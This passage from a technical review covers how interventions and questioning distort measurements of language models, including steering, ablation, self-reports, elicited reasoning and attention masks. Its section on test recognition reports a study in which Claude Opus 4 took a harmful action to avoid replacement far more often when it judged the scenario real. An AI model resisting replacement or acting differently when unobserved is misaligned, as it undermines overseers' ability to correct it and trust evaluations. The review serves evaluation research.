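The vector $(0.6, 0.224, 0.768)$ has the same length and the same similarity to the target, but its cost is only

$$0.6^2 + 0.376^2 + 25 \times 0.032^2 = 0.53$$

It is further from the original activation than Slerp's result, but most of the additional movement is in a cheap direction.

Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often steering produced the intended behaviour and how accurately the steered models answered six benchmarks of 100 questions each. When COAST and plain addition of the vector produced the behaviour equally often, accuracy with COAST was up to 20% higher. COAST slowed the models by 0.9% to 4%.

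Slerp did about as well, though, without using $\Sigma$. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods differed by at most 0.33 percentage points in accuracy and about 2 points in how often they produced the behaviour. Most of the improvement over plain addition therefore seems to come from preserving the activation's length, which both methods do. Nguyen and colleagues also report that accuracy falls as their measure of damage rises, with a correlation stronger than $-0.9$. But they compared edits of different strengths, and stronger steering would raise almost any measure of damage while lowering accuracy. They did not measure side effects on other behaviours, such as the ones Ong and colleagues found.

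### When other parts compensate

Researchers use ablation to measure how important a component is by removing it and seeing how much worse the model does. The result can understate the component's importance if another part of the model compensates. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated, so the output changed less than expected. This is now usually called self-repair.

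*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads in models of various sizes and families. The compensation was usually incomplete. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, which have no later attention or feed-forward part to compensate for their removal. A likely cause there is the final normalisation step, which rescales the remaining contributions when one disappears.

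*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading ablation can be in a well-studied case. GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads help copy the right name to the output. The correct name outscores the other by 2.57 on average, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28. That small change understates how much the heads matter, since removing them together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

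To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing each head $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of main heads $S$. They rank heads by how much the effect grows:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}_{u \mid S} - \mathcal{E}_u$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change in the model's output. This score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time. The best score based only on the intact model managed 67%, where chance is 50%. When they removed the main heads but held the backups they had found at their original outputs, the margin fell sharply, which confirms that these heads were doing the compensating.

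Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until something removes the main heads. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that some components always oppose the main signal, in proportion to its strength. On this account, weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, so the output changes less than the signal does, and no dormant component has to become active.

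They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. One or two neurons in each model carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it in steps. If a neuron takes one value on a statement and another on a matching statement with the opposite answer, let $m$ be the midpoint and $\Delta$ the second value minus the first. Setting the neuron to $v$ gives a dose

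$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and $-1$ swaps in the value from the opposite statement. If a later component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay constant until some dose and then change. The contributions instead followed straight lines,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

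where $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the correct verdict. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between. Of 81 components tested, 52 moved against the main signal and 16 moved with it. These proportions would not hold for a whole network, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components that write words related to truth or falsity. The lines also held only between doses of $-1$ and 1. Beyond that, the response levelled off.

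The same pattern appeared in the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John. Of the ten heads the intervention could reach, seven followed a straight line, and all of these opposed the main signal. This is evidence against the idea that self-repair always needs a dormant backup, though three heads in the circuit did not fit the new account.

On either account, the damage from removing a component doesn't measure what it does in the intact model. The dose also shows how arbitrary some ablations are. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero gives a dose of $-2$, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement would. If the two values were 1 and $-1$, zero ablation would give a dose of 0 and remove the difference exactly. Two neurons can therefore seem to differ in importance because the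 same procedure gave them different doses.

### Activations the model never produces

An edit can also create an activation that no text would produce. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) warns that breaking a behaviour this way is weak evidence of which components normally produce it. In one swap, Loos and Eberle had models trained to convert sentences into a formal notation use the original model's keys and values throughout, and 17% to 41% of the models' answers broke down into endless repetition. A score of zero on such an answer doesn't show that the swap removed the information needed for the task.

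A successful edit can also mislead. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show how activations can be unnatural even when each number in them is normal on its own. Suppose a model's activations have two numbers and fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both natural, but copying the first number of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations in real models when they patched average differences, substituted SAE reconstructions, or swapped learned directions.

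Leaving the natural range can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix $W$, and the unnatural part $\delta$ of the edit satisfies $W\delta = 0$, then

$$W(h + \delta) = Wh$$

and the layer's output stays the same. But suppose the next layer contains a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$. Inside the circle, $x_1 + x_2$ never exceeds 1.41, so the neuron always outputs zero. At $(1, 1)$ it outputs 0.5. If this neuron happens to push towards the answer the researcher predicted, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the host model never uses. Grant and colleagues call such cases pernicious.

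In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added units to four language models that stay inactive on every test prompt but can activate when an edit pushes the model outside its usual range. After each edit, they switched the added units off to see whether the answer depended on them. They ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks: choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and choosing "he" or "she".

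On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying edits that succeeded through the hidden units. It ranked them as further away than other successful edits only 21% to 46% of the time. Liu and Chen did better by looking at the effects in later layers. They reran each edit while keeping every later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. In the same kind of ranking test, this identified wrong-mechanism successes with 82% to 100% accuracy when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it often failed when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

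Edits chosen by optimisation were especially likely to rely on the hidden units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping the activation's component along it produces the desired answer. When the hidden units pushed neurons out of range on the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes depended mainly on those units. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activations in later layers reduced this share to under 5%.

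In the original models, without planted units, the problem seems much rarer. At most 0.8% of successful edits in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons outside their natural range. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, with about 30% of DAS's successes on verb agreement relying on such neurons when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction that carried the information. These rates don't include unnatural combinations of normal values, which the test can miss. The rates still suggest that simple patches are less risky than directions trained to produce a particular answer.

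### Models that detect the edit

A language model can sometimes report that someone has changed its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, injected vectors representing concepts such as "justice" or "betrayal" into Claude Opus 4.1 and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. It sometimes said yes and named the concept. Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and the model then reported an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials. The words it gave had no discernible pattern ("mirror", "Pennsylvania"), so it may have detected a disturbance and made up the content.

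When a model reports that a steering vector has been injected, the vector may simply have made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested this in open models and found that vectors that push towards affirmative answers could not explain the results. The models never reported an injection when there had been none. Models trained only to predict text, and not yet as assistants, could not detect injections.

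Training can make models far more reliable at detecting steering. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to recognise steering, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms. The trained models did not resist steering any better, and on a test of factual questions, steering affected them more than it had before training.

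If a safety test steers a model to see how it behaves in some state, the model's response may partly reflect that it detected the steering. None of these experiments measured how often that happens in practice.

### Separating the finding from the disturbance

Researchers can check what an edit's result means by comparing it with the results of other edits that share some of its properties. The simplest comparison is with a sham run, which follows the same procedure but changes nothing. A model that reports a change on every run will score 100% on edited runs, so a model's reports are evidence of detection only if their rate differs between edited and sham runs.

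*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compared models' answers on edited and sham runs for eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters. In the two models it studied most closely, the answers distinguished the edited run from the sham in 50.07% of 11,216 pairs, against 50% by chance. In a smaller test of all eight, no model did convincingly better than chance. The procedure can detect this ability, because a model trained to report such edits correctly identified all 100 edited runs and all 100 shams.

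These results need not contradict Lindsey's, because the models were different and the edits did not represent recognisable concepts. Lindsey's results with random vectors suggest that such edits are harder to notice.

Shams can't show whether a model responds to a particular edit or to any disturbance of similar severity, so researchers need a comparison edit that does equal damage. A random vector of the same length as the real edit usually disturbs a model less. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* therefore adjusted a random edit to change the next-token probabilities as much as the real edit did. This worked for Qwen2.5-7B, where the average changes were 0.231 and 0.234 on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, but the random edit was about 40% too disruptive for Mistral-7B. The other six models had only a random vector of fixed length for comparison.

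Gong and colleagues used the same idea to test their method for finding backup heads. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 whose removal caused damage most similar to that from removing the real main heads. In the ranking test, removing these sets identified the known backups only 40% of the time, compared with about 94% for the real main heads. The backups were therefore responding to the loss of particular heads. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for an image-recognition network. Its comparison edits matched the real ones in length and position but were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The network's compensation depended on the content that an edit removed, not on the edit's size.

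Patching a model with its own activations from the same run tests the patching procedure because, as Loos and Eberle point out, it should change nothing. If the output does change, the cause must be the software or its rounding, and the same fault could affect every other patch in the experiment.

When the experiment involves questioning the model, the researcher can also remove the edit before asking. Otherwise the edit acts on the question too, and the model may answer a distorted version of it. Even after the edit is removed, traces of it remain in the KV cache. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* compared answers with the edit active and removed, and found no detection of the edit in either case, but it used only 10 to 12 pairs of runs per model in each condition.

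In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could detect concepts injected into only the earlier part of its context. By default, the model answered that nothing had happened, and its sensitivity to the injection was 0.3%. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. A logit lens showed signs of detection inside the model even when its answers denied the injection. Asking a model whether it noticed an edit can therefore miss a disturbance that is detectable in its activations.

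## Asking the model: how elicited reasoning and reports change answers

Asking a language model a question does not edit any of its activations directly, but the question and the reply both join the context, and later tokens attend to them. The attention formula shows what this does to a single head. Suppose a researcher inserts some tokens before position $t$, and the head's queries, keys and values for all other tokens stay the same. The attention weights must still add up to 1, so the inserted tokens take a share $\beta$ from the rest, and the head's output changes from $o_t$ to

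$$o'_t = (1-\beta)\,o_t + \beta\, n_t$$

where $n_t$ is the weighted average of the inserted tokens' values. The exponentials in the formula are never zero, so $\beta$ is always positive, though it may be tiny. In higher layers the queries, keys and values change as well. Added text therefore almost always alters later activations, and researchers have to measure whether it alters them enough to matter.

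Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, measured how probe scores change when a model is asked to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it is from 0 to 9. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight open models and trained a linear probe for each of the four states. They asked the rating question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns. The probe's score at the start of the reply to the rating question differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its score at the start of the reply to the user's real next message. Asking about the length of the previous response shifted the score just as much, even though that question doesn't mention feelings.

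The ratings were also weak evidence of the model's state before the question. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive association, the probe explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings when read after the question, but only 2.0% when read during the preceding response. Even after the question, the rating was more closely associated with the probe for the same state than with the other three probes in only 9 of 32 combinations. A happiness rating is therefore weak evidence about the state the researcher wanted to measure.

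### Native and elicited reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before answering, whether or not the user asks for it. If a developer deploys a model with this setting on, the reasoning is called native because it is part of the model's normal run, and reading it afterwards changes nothing. Elicited reasoning is text the model writes only because the measurer asked for it, and the answer that follows can depend on it. The same words can be native in one study and elicited in another. If a company runs a model with reasoning off and an auditor turns it on to see how the model reaches its decisions, the auditor is studying a different computation from the one the company uses.

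Average scores can hide how often reasoning changes a model's results. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, gave five Qwen3 models 541 prompts with checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas, and ran each prompt with built-in reasoning on and off, keeping the weights and task wording the same. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction by only 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. But prompts that go from fail to pass cancel out those that go from pass to fail in the average. For Qwen3-14B, 4.8% of prompts went from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail, so the result changed on 10.2% of prompts. Across the five models, this share ranged from 10% to 20%.

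### The Director Task

The Director Task is a psychology experiment about seeing things from another person's position. A participant and a director sit on opposite sides of a grid of objects, some of which only the participant can see. When the director asks for "the small candle", the participant should ignore any smaller candle that the director can't see, but even adults sometimes reach for it.

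Researchers have adapted the task for vision-language models, which process images as well as text. They often ask the model what the director can see and then which object it would move. If the model reports the director's view correctly but chooses the wrong object, they conclude that it can work out the view but fails to use it. This conclusion assumes that asking for the report doesn't affect the choice.

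In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in September and October 2026. They made 160 images of numbered blocks on a table, with a partition that hides the largest block from a director on the far side. The director says "move the largest block", and the model has to give the number of the block it will move. The two prompts are identical except that one also asks which blocks the director can see and includes a space for the answer. Each model answered each prompt five times per image, so it gave 800 replies to each prompt.

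| Model | Chose the hidden block without the question | With the question | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% | +11.8 (8.8 to 14.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% | +11.8 (9.1 to 14.4) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% | +46.0 (41.4 to 50.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% | +88.3 (85.3 to 91.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% | +77.4 (73.3 to 81.4) |
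| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% | +41.0 (35.2 to 46.9) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% | +16.9 (11.8 to 22.0) |
| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% | −0.6 (−2.1 to 0.8) |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% | −0.4 (−3.1 to 2.3) |

Asking what the director could see made six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 points more often, and Qwen3.8-27B 17 points more often. The question had no clear effect on Grok 4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable GPT model in the study, received only the prompt with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies, so the question can hardly have made it do worse. The models' reports were mostly right. In one set of runs, the six GPT models listed the visible blocks correctly in 88% to 97% of replies.

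Asking instead how many blocks were on the table had much less effect. The five GPT models that Guo and colleagues tested chose the hidden block at most 5.4 points more often than with no first question. Qwen3.8-27B chose it 15.3 points less often, so counting blocks is not a neutral task for every model. Telling four of the models which blocks the director could see also had much less effect than asking them. Only GPT-6 Sol chose the hidden block more often after being told, by 20.8 points.

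On three GPT models, the question still raised hidden-block choices by 19 to 63 points when it came after the request and the model wrote its report after choosing. The written report couldn't have caused this increase, but these models reason before they reply and could have worked out the director's view then.

Guo and colleagues think the visibility question changes how the models interpret the request. "The largest block" could mean the largest one the director can see or the largest on the table, and the prompt didn't say which. After being asked what the director can see, a model may assume that a question about its own move refers to what it can see itself. On three GPT models, asking about visibility first raised hidden-block choices by 49 to 88 points when the second question was which block the model would move, but by at most 3.6 points when it was which number the director *meant*.

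Qwen3.8-27B's written reasoning fits this explanation. In its reasoning, the model picked the largest block from its own viewpoint in 39% of replies with the visibility question and 12% without it. In 318 of the 334 replies that chose the hidden block after the question, the reasoning stated or implied that the director couldn't see that block. GPT-6 Astra classified these texts. Two people checked a sample of 36, and one agreed with its reading of the request on all 36 and the other on 34. The GPT models under test did not return their reasoning, so the evidence for them comes only from changes in wording.

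Adding a sentence to the prompt resolved the ambiguity by stating that the director didn't know about the hidden blocks and was referring only to visible ones. With this sentence, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct report but still chose the hidden block. The original pattern therefore did not show that the models couldn't use the director's view.

A study using an earlier version of the task found the opposite effect. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), nine models moved the correct block in 12.0% of cases when they received only the request, and in 59.3% when the prompt first asked what the director could see. GPT-5.5 was tested in both studies. The question raised its score from 0 to 10 correct moves out of 12 in the earlier study, but made it choose the hidden block more often in the later one.

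The two studies used different scenes, wording and labels, and neither shows which difference reversed the effect. They also had very different baselines. Without the question, the models in the earlier study moved the hidden block in 77.8% of cases, which left a lot of room for improvement, while four of the six GPT models in the later study already chose correctly more than 90% of the time. Researchers can't apply a standard correction for asking the question, because even the direction of the effect depends on the test.

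### Paired prompts as a baseline

Researchers can test a question like any other instrument, by comparing runs with and without it. The two prompts should differ only in the question and the space for its answer, and they should be run in the same period. GPT-6 Sol's rate of choosing the hidden block varied by up to 8.1 points between batches with identical prompts, so Guo and colleagues mixed the prompts they wanted to compare in random order. They also treated each scene, rather than each reply, as a separate observation when calculating uncertainty, because five replies about one picture tend to be alike.

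Comparing answers with and without a question doesn't show whether a change came from the question's meaning or just from adding text. GPT-6 Luna combined a correct report with a hidden-block choice 13.3 points less often when a sentence was added saying that a computer program had drawn the picture. Also testing irrelevant text, or a question on another subject, helps to detect an effect of adding text.

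### How one answer affects the next

A model's own answers can also affect its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied this in 22 open models with pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. He inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first question and measured its response to the second. The two conversations differed by a single token. With $\ell$ for the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question and $a_1$ for the first answer, the effect is

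$$\kappa = \ell(a_1 = \text{Yes}) - \ell(a_1 = \text{No})$$

$\kappa$ is positive when the first answer makes the same answer more likely next time, and negative when it makes it less likely. Across 3,600 question pairs, the inserted answer changed the probability of "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

The effect was positive for between 12% and 100% of pairs, depending on the model, so consistency alone does not explain the models' answers. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing the system prompt (the instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the usual direction. The effect was positive for 12% of pairs with a prompt to answer as a survey respondent, but for 81% with a prompt to act as an assistant.

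Armstrong traced the effect to one direction in each model's residual stream. Removing this direction across a range of layers left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random direction left most of it. But using this removal to correct a test can also change answers for other reasons. Even when it spared the first token, which limited the damage to the model, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models changed their answers to 22% to 40% of questions asked on their own. The study used only yes-or-no questions and inserted answers, so answers that a model writes itself may have a different effect.

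Questionnaires can have a similar effect on behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions, then tested their behaviour in either the same conversation or a separate one. For sycophancy, the tendency to go along with others' opinions, reports and behaviour correlated at 0.47 in the same conversation and −0.07 in separate ones. The models' reports stayed fairly consistent across the two setups but their sycophantic behaviour did not, so answering the questionnaire had apparently influenced how they behaved afterwards.

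Other behaviours depended less on the questionnaire. For a test of honesty about confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The questionnaires also described ways of behaving that the models could adopt, so the wording may have influenced the models more than their own answers did. Either way, a strong correlation within one conversation doesn't show that a self-report will predict what the model does elsewhere.

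### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, often improves its answers. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) reports that it often worsens answers to questions about the position of objects in pictures. Short chains of thought significantly lowered accuracy in six of eight open vision-language models, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. Neutral text of the same length changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points in all eight, as long as it came in a separate turn before the answer. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered more than its length.

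To find out whether the models still used the picture after reasoning, Zhang kept a model's reasoning fixed, without its conclusion, and replaced the picture with one in which the other shape was in front. If $y$ is the correct answer for the original picture, the effect of the picture is

$$E = P(y \mid \text{original picture}) - P(y \mid \text{replacement})$$

An effect of 100 points would mean the answer always followed the picture. For Molmo-7B-D, the effect was 76.5 points when it answered directly and 8.9 when its reasoning was in the context. Across the seven models, the effect with reasoning ranged from 2.0 to 8.9 points. Once the models had written which shape was in front, they mostly answered from that description.

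Whether this helped depended largely on whether the description was more accurate than the direct answer. When answering directly, several models tended to pick the lower shape as the closer one. Reasoning weakened this tendency, and three models gained 3.5 to 4.8 points on pictures where choosing the lower shape didn't help. Molmo, which had already judged the overlaps well, lost 13.1 points. Some models can avoid the problem, as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon tended to follow the new picture even when it contradicted their own text.

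Reasoning also had mixed effects on how well models followed written instructions. In Senthil Kumar's tests, it improved compliance by 5.3 points for instructions about counting or organising the whole response, and reduced it by 8.5 points for instructions requiring an exact form. Longer answers explained much of the reduction, which shrank to between 1.6 and 2.3 points when the answers with and without reasoning had similar lengths. He grouped the instructions after seeing the Qwen3 results, but compliance for the same two groups also moved in opposite directions in all four Hunyuan models he tested.

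More reasoning can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined 80 competition mathematics runs in which a longer reasoning budget turned a right answer into a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly abandoned the correct answer. In one case, it found the right count, 220, then double-checked and changed it to 198.

### Models that reason when told not to

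To measure the effect of reasoning, a researcher needs answers produced without it, and switching off a model's reasoning mode may not be enough. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined six models that let users turn reasoning off or reduce it to a minimum. At these settings, 99.69% of responses to open-ended mathematics questions still contained explicit reasoning. Telling the models to give only the answer reduced this to 62.00%.

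A comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" may therefore compare two kinds of reasoning, so matching answers don't show that reasoning makes no difference. The researcher first has to read the "reasoning off" responses to check whether they contain reasoning.

Stronger controls can make answers less accurate. The strict instruction lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 points on average in the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely. When Lei and colleagues started the response with "The answer is" and made the model continue, accuracy on the first answer fell from 83.78% to 32.76% in the four models tested. Poor performance under such a restriction could mean that the model needs written steps to solve the problem, or that the restriction puts it in an unfamiliar situation.

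Yes-or-no questions make it easier to get a baseline with little explicit reasoning. With the mode off, only 5.15% of responses to them contained explicit reasoning, and the strict instruction reduced this to 0.12%. Zhang's method for multiple-choice questions leaves the model no chance to write any reasoning, because it supplies the start of an answer and compares the probabilities of the option letters. With either method, the model can still do intermediate computation in its activations.

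### Does elicited reasoning explain the original answer?

Elicited reasoning can't have caused an answer that the model gave without it. The reasoning might still describe what influenced that answer, but getting the same answer with and without reasoning is not enough to show this, because a model can reach the same answer in different ways.

Reasoning can also change how firmly a model sticks to an answer. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured Qwen3-32B to give up correct answers. The model gave them up more often with reasoning off than on. With reasoning on, the written reasoning was still correct in about half the cases where the final answer first became wrong. An auditor who turned reasoning on and read only the reasoning would have overestimated how often the model kept its correct answers with reasoning off.

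A separate question is whether reasoning explains the answer that follows it. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint when the model switches to the hinted answer. In Zaman and Srivastava (2025), *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, three small models failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of these cases, according to an AI judge. This omission doesn't show that the reasoning had no influence on the answer, though many researchers would call such reasoning unfaithful.

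Zaman and Srivastava measured that influence with mediation analysis, which separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning it produces. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the average direct and indirect effects are

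$$\text{Direct} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)], \qquad \text{Indirect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

Suppose $p_h(x, c)$ is 10%. If adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If removing the hint but keeping the reasoning produced with it gives 35%, the indirect effect is 25 points.

The professor's hint had an indirect effect that was reliably different from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, and often about as large as the direct effect. The reasoning therefore passed on some of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Results for larger models were less uniform. In Qwen-3-32B, a hint hidden in the question's metadata had a negative indirect effect, so the reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

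The AI judge was also unreliable, with 36% precision and 31% recall, so some of the reasoning it counted as silent may have mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

Even if the indirect effect is real, the reasoning may not be a good explanation, because someone who reads only the reasoning would not learn that the professor's opinion had influenced it. Finding where the influence enters requires further experiments. *Thought Branches* (2025) does this by regenerating the reasoning from different points and measuring how the final answers change.

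Written reasoning can also affect a model's answer even if the model doesn't follow the argument. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) gave models finished reasoning and asked only for the final answer. In one set of 1,500 trials, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with it. Accuracy was still 83.5% with the sentences shuffled and 69.6% with all the words shuffled. Most of the benefit came from the words and short phrases rather than the order of the steps.

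Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference in Wang and Wei's tests, but a wrong stated answer can override the reasoning before it. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a model given correct steps that ended in a wrong answer repeated that answer in 63% of trials. An experiment that changes both the steps and the stated conclusion therefore can't show which of them the model used.

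The influence of reasoning also depends on the prompt. In 100 examples from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), 58% of responses contained at least one step that mattered to the answer when the prompt gave no cue about what to say, compared with 15% when it gave one. Reasoning that matters in an ordinary run may therefore matter much less in a test that adds a strong cue.

### The same problem in research on people

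Asking people whether they will do something can change whether they do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Earlier survey questions can also change how people interpret later ones. Guo and colleagues cite a study that asked people about their relationship and then about their life as a whole. When the researchers introduced the questions together, people answered the second as if it excluded their relationship. The visibility question in the Director Task may work similarly, though nobody has tested whether it changes people's choices too.

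Think-aloud studies, in which people say what they are thinking as they solve a problem, offer a closer comparison with written reasoning. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 comparisons in 2011 and found that voicing thoughts had almost no effect on performance, whereas having to describe or explain them tended to improve it. However, Zhang points out that people who describe a face in words may later be worse at recognising it. The analogy with language models is loose, because written reasoning gives a model more tokens to compute with, while people who think aloud may only be voicing thoughts they would have had anyway.

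### When a model recognises a test

A model can also behave differently because it thinks someone is testing it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could take a harmful action to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider whether the situation was real. It took the harmful action in 55.1% of runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded it was being tested.

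The difference is large, but it doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model behave better. The researchers grouped the runs by the model's own conclusion, and something else in its reasoning could have affected both that conclusion and what it did next. The instruction to consider whether the situation was real may also have changed the model's behaviour, so either percentage might be different without it.

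## Designs that let information flow only from the model to the instrument

A question in a model's context changes what the model computes next because later tokens attend to it. An attention mask can prevent this by stopping the host model's tokens from attending to the instrument's. In a causal model, placing the instrument's tokens last leaves the computation on all earlier tokens unchanged. An adapter that switches on only at the instrument's tokens lets researchers train the instrument without changing how the host processes the rest. Like Bypass Observation, these designs keep readings out of the host's computation, but they let the instrument use the host's attention to attend to the whole transcript.

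### Blocking attention in one direction

An early version of the mask comes from work on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Researchers often adapt CLIP to a new task by adding a few trainable vectors, called prompts, to its input while leaving its weights fixed. *Read-only Prompt Optimization for Vision-Language Few-shot Learning* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the prompts still change CLIP's activations, because CLIP's own tokens attend to them. The paper called this an "internal representation shift" and introduced read-only prompts to avoid it. These prompts can attend to CLIP's tokens, but the mask prevents attention in the other direction.

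Suppose that a model has three tokens of its own, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and that all of them normally attend to each other. A researcher adds one instrument token, $s$. With rows for the token that attends and columns for the token it attends to, both in the order $h_1, h_2, h_3, s$, the mask is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

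A 1 allows attention and a 0 blocks it. The three zeros in the last column prevent the host's tokens from attending to $s$, while the last row lets $s$ attend to everything.

To block an entry, the program adds $-\infty$ to the match between query and key before the softmax. The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so the blocked token drops out of the numerator and denominator of the attention formula. For example, suppose the exponentials for $h_2$ are 2, 1 and 1 on the host's tokens and 4 on $s$. Without the instrument, the host's tokens get weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Adding $s$ without a mask reduces these to 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, because $s$ takes half of the total. The mask restores the original weights exactly. Setting the weight of $s$ to zero after the softmax would not work, because the other weights would still sum to 1/2.

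The host's activations are then the same at every layer as they would be without the instrument token, by the same kind of induction as for Bypass Observation. In the first layer, each host token compares the same query with the same keys and averages the same values, so its attention output is unchanged. The feed-forward part works on each token separately, so the second layer also starts from the same host activations, and the argument repeats up to the last layer. The instrument token receives information from the host but can't send any back, because every route from $s$ to a host token passes through a blocked entry at some layer.

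Lee and colleagues' mask is stricter than one-way flow requires, since it also stops the prompts from attending to each other. The prompts still extracted a lot of information from CLIP. After training on 16 pictures per class, the method averaged 81.1% accuracy on those classes across 11 image datasets, compared with 69.3% for CLIP without adaptation. On classes absent from training, it averaged 75.0%, while two earlier methods that let CLIP attend to the prompts averaged 63.2% and 71.7%. The methods differ in other ways, so the mask may not account for the whole improvement.

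### Masks in models that read in both directions

Diffusion language models need such a mask because they have no causal order, so every token can attend to every other. They start from a row of blanks and fill in several at each step. *LEAP* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) uses an instrument to find blanks that the model can safely fill early, meaning those whose predictions would stay the same once the model had filled in the others.

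The method appends likely words for the blanks and a second copy of each blank to the text. Each copied blank attends to the original text and to the likely words for other blanks, but not to those for its own, which would give away the answer. The original text attends only to itself. A single pass gives two predictions for each blank, one from the original text alone and one that also uses the likely words for the other blanks.

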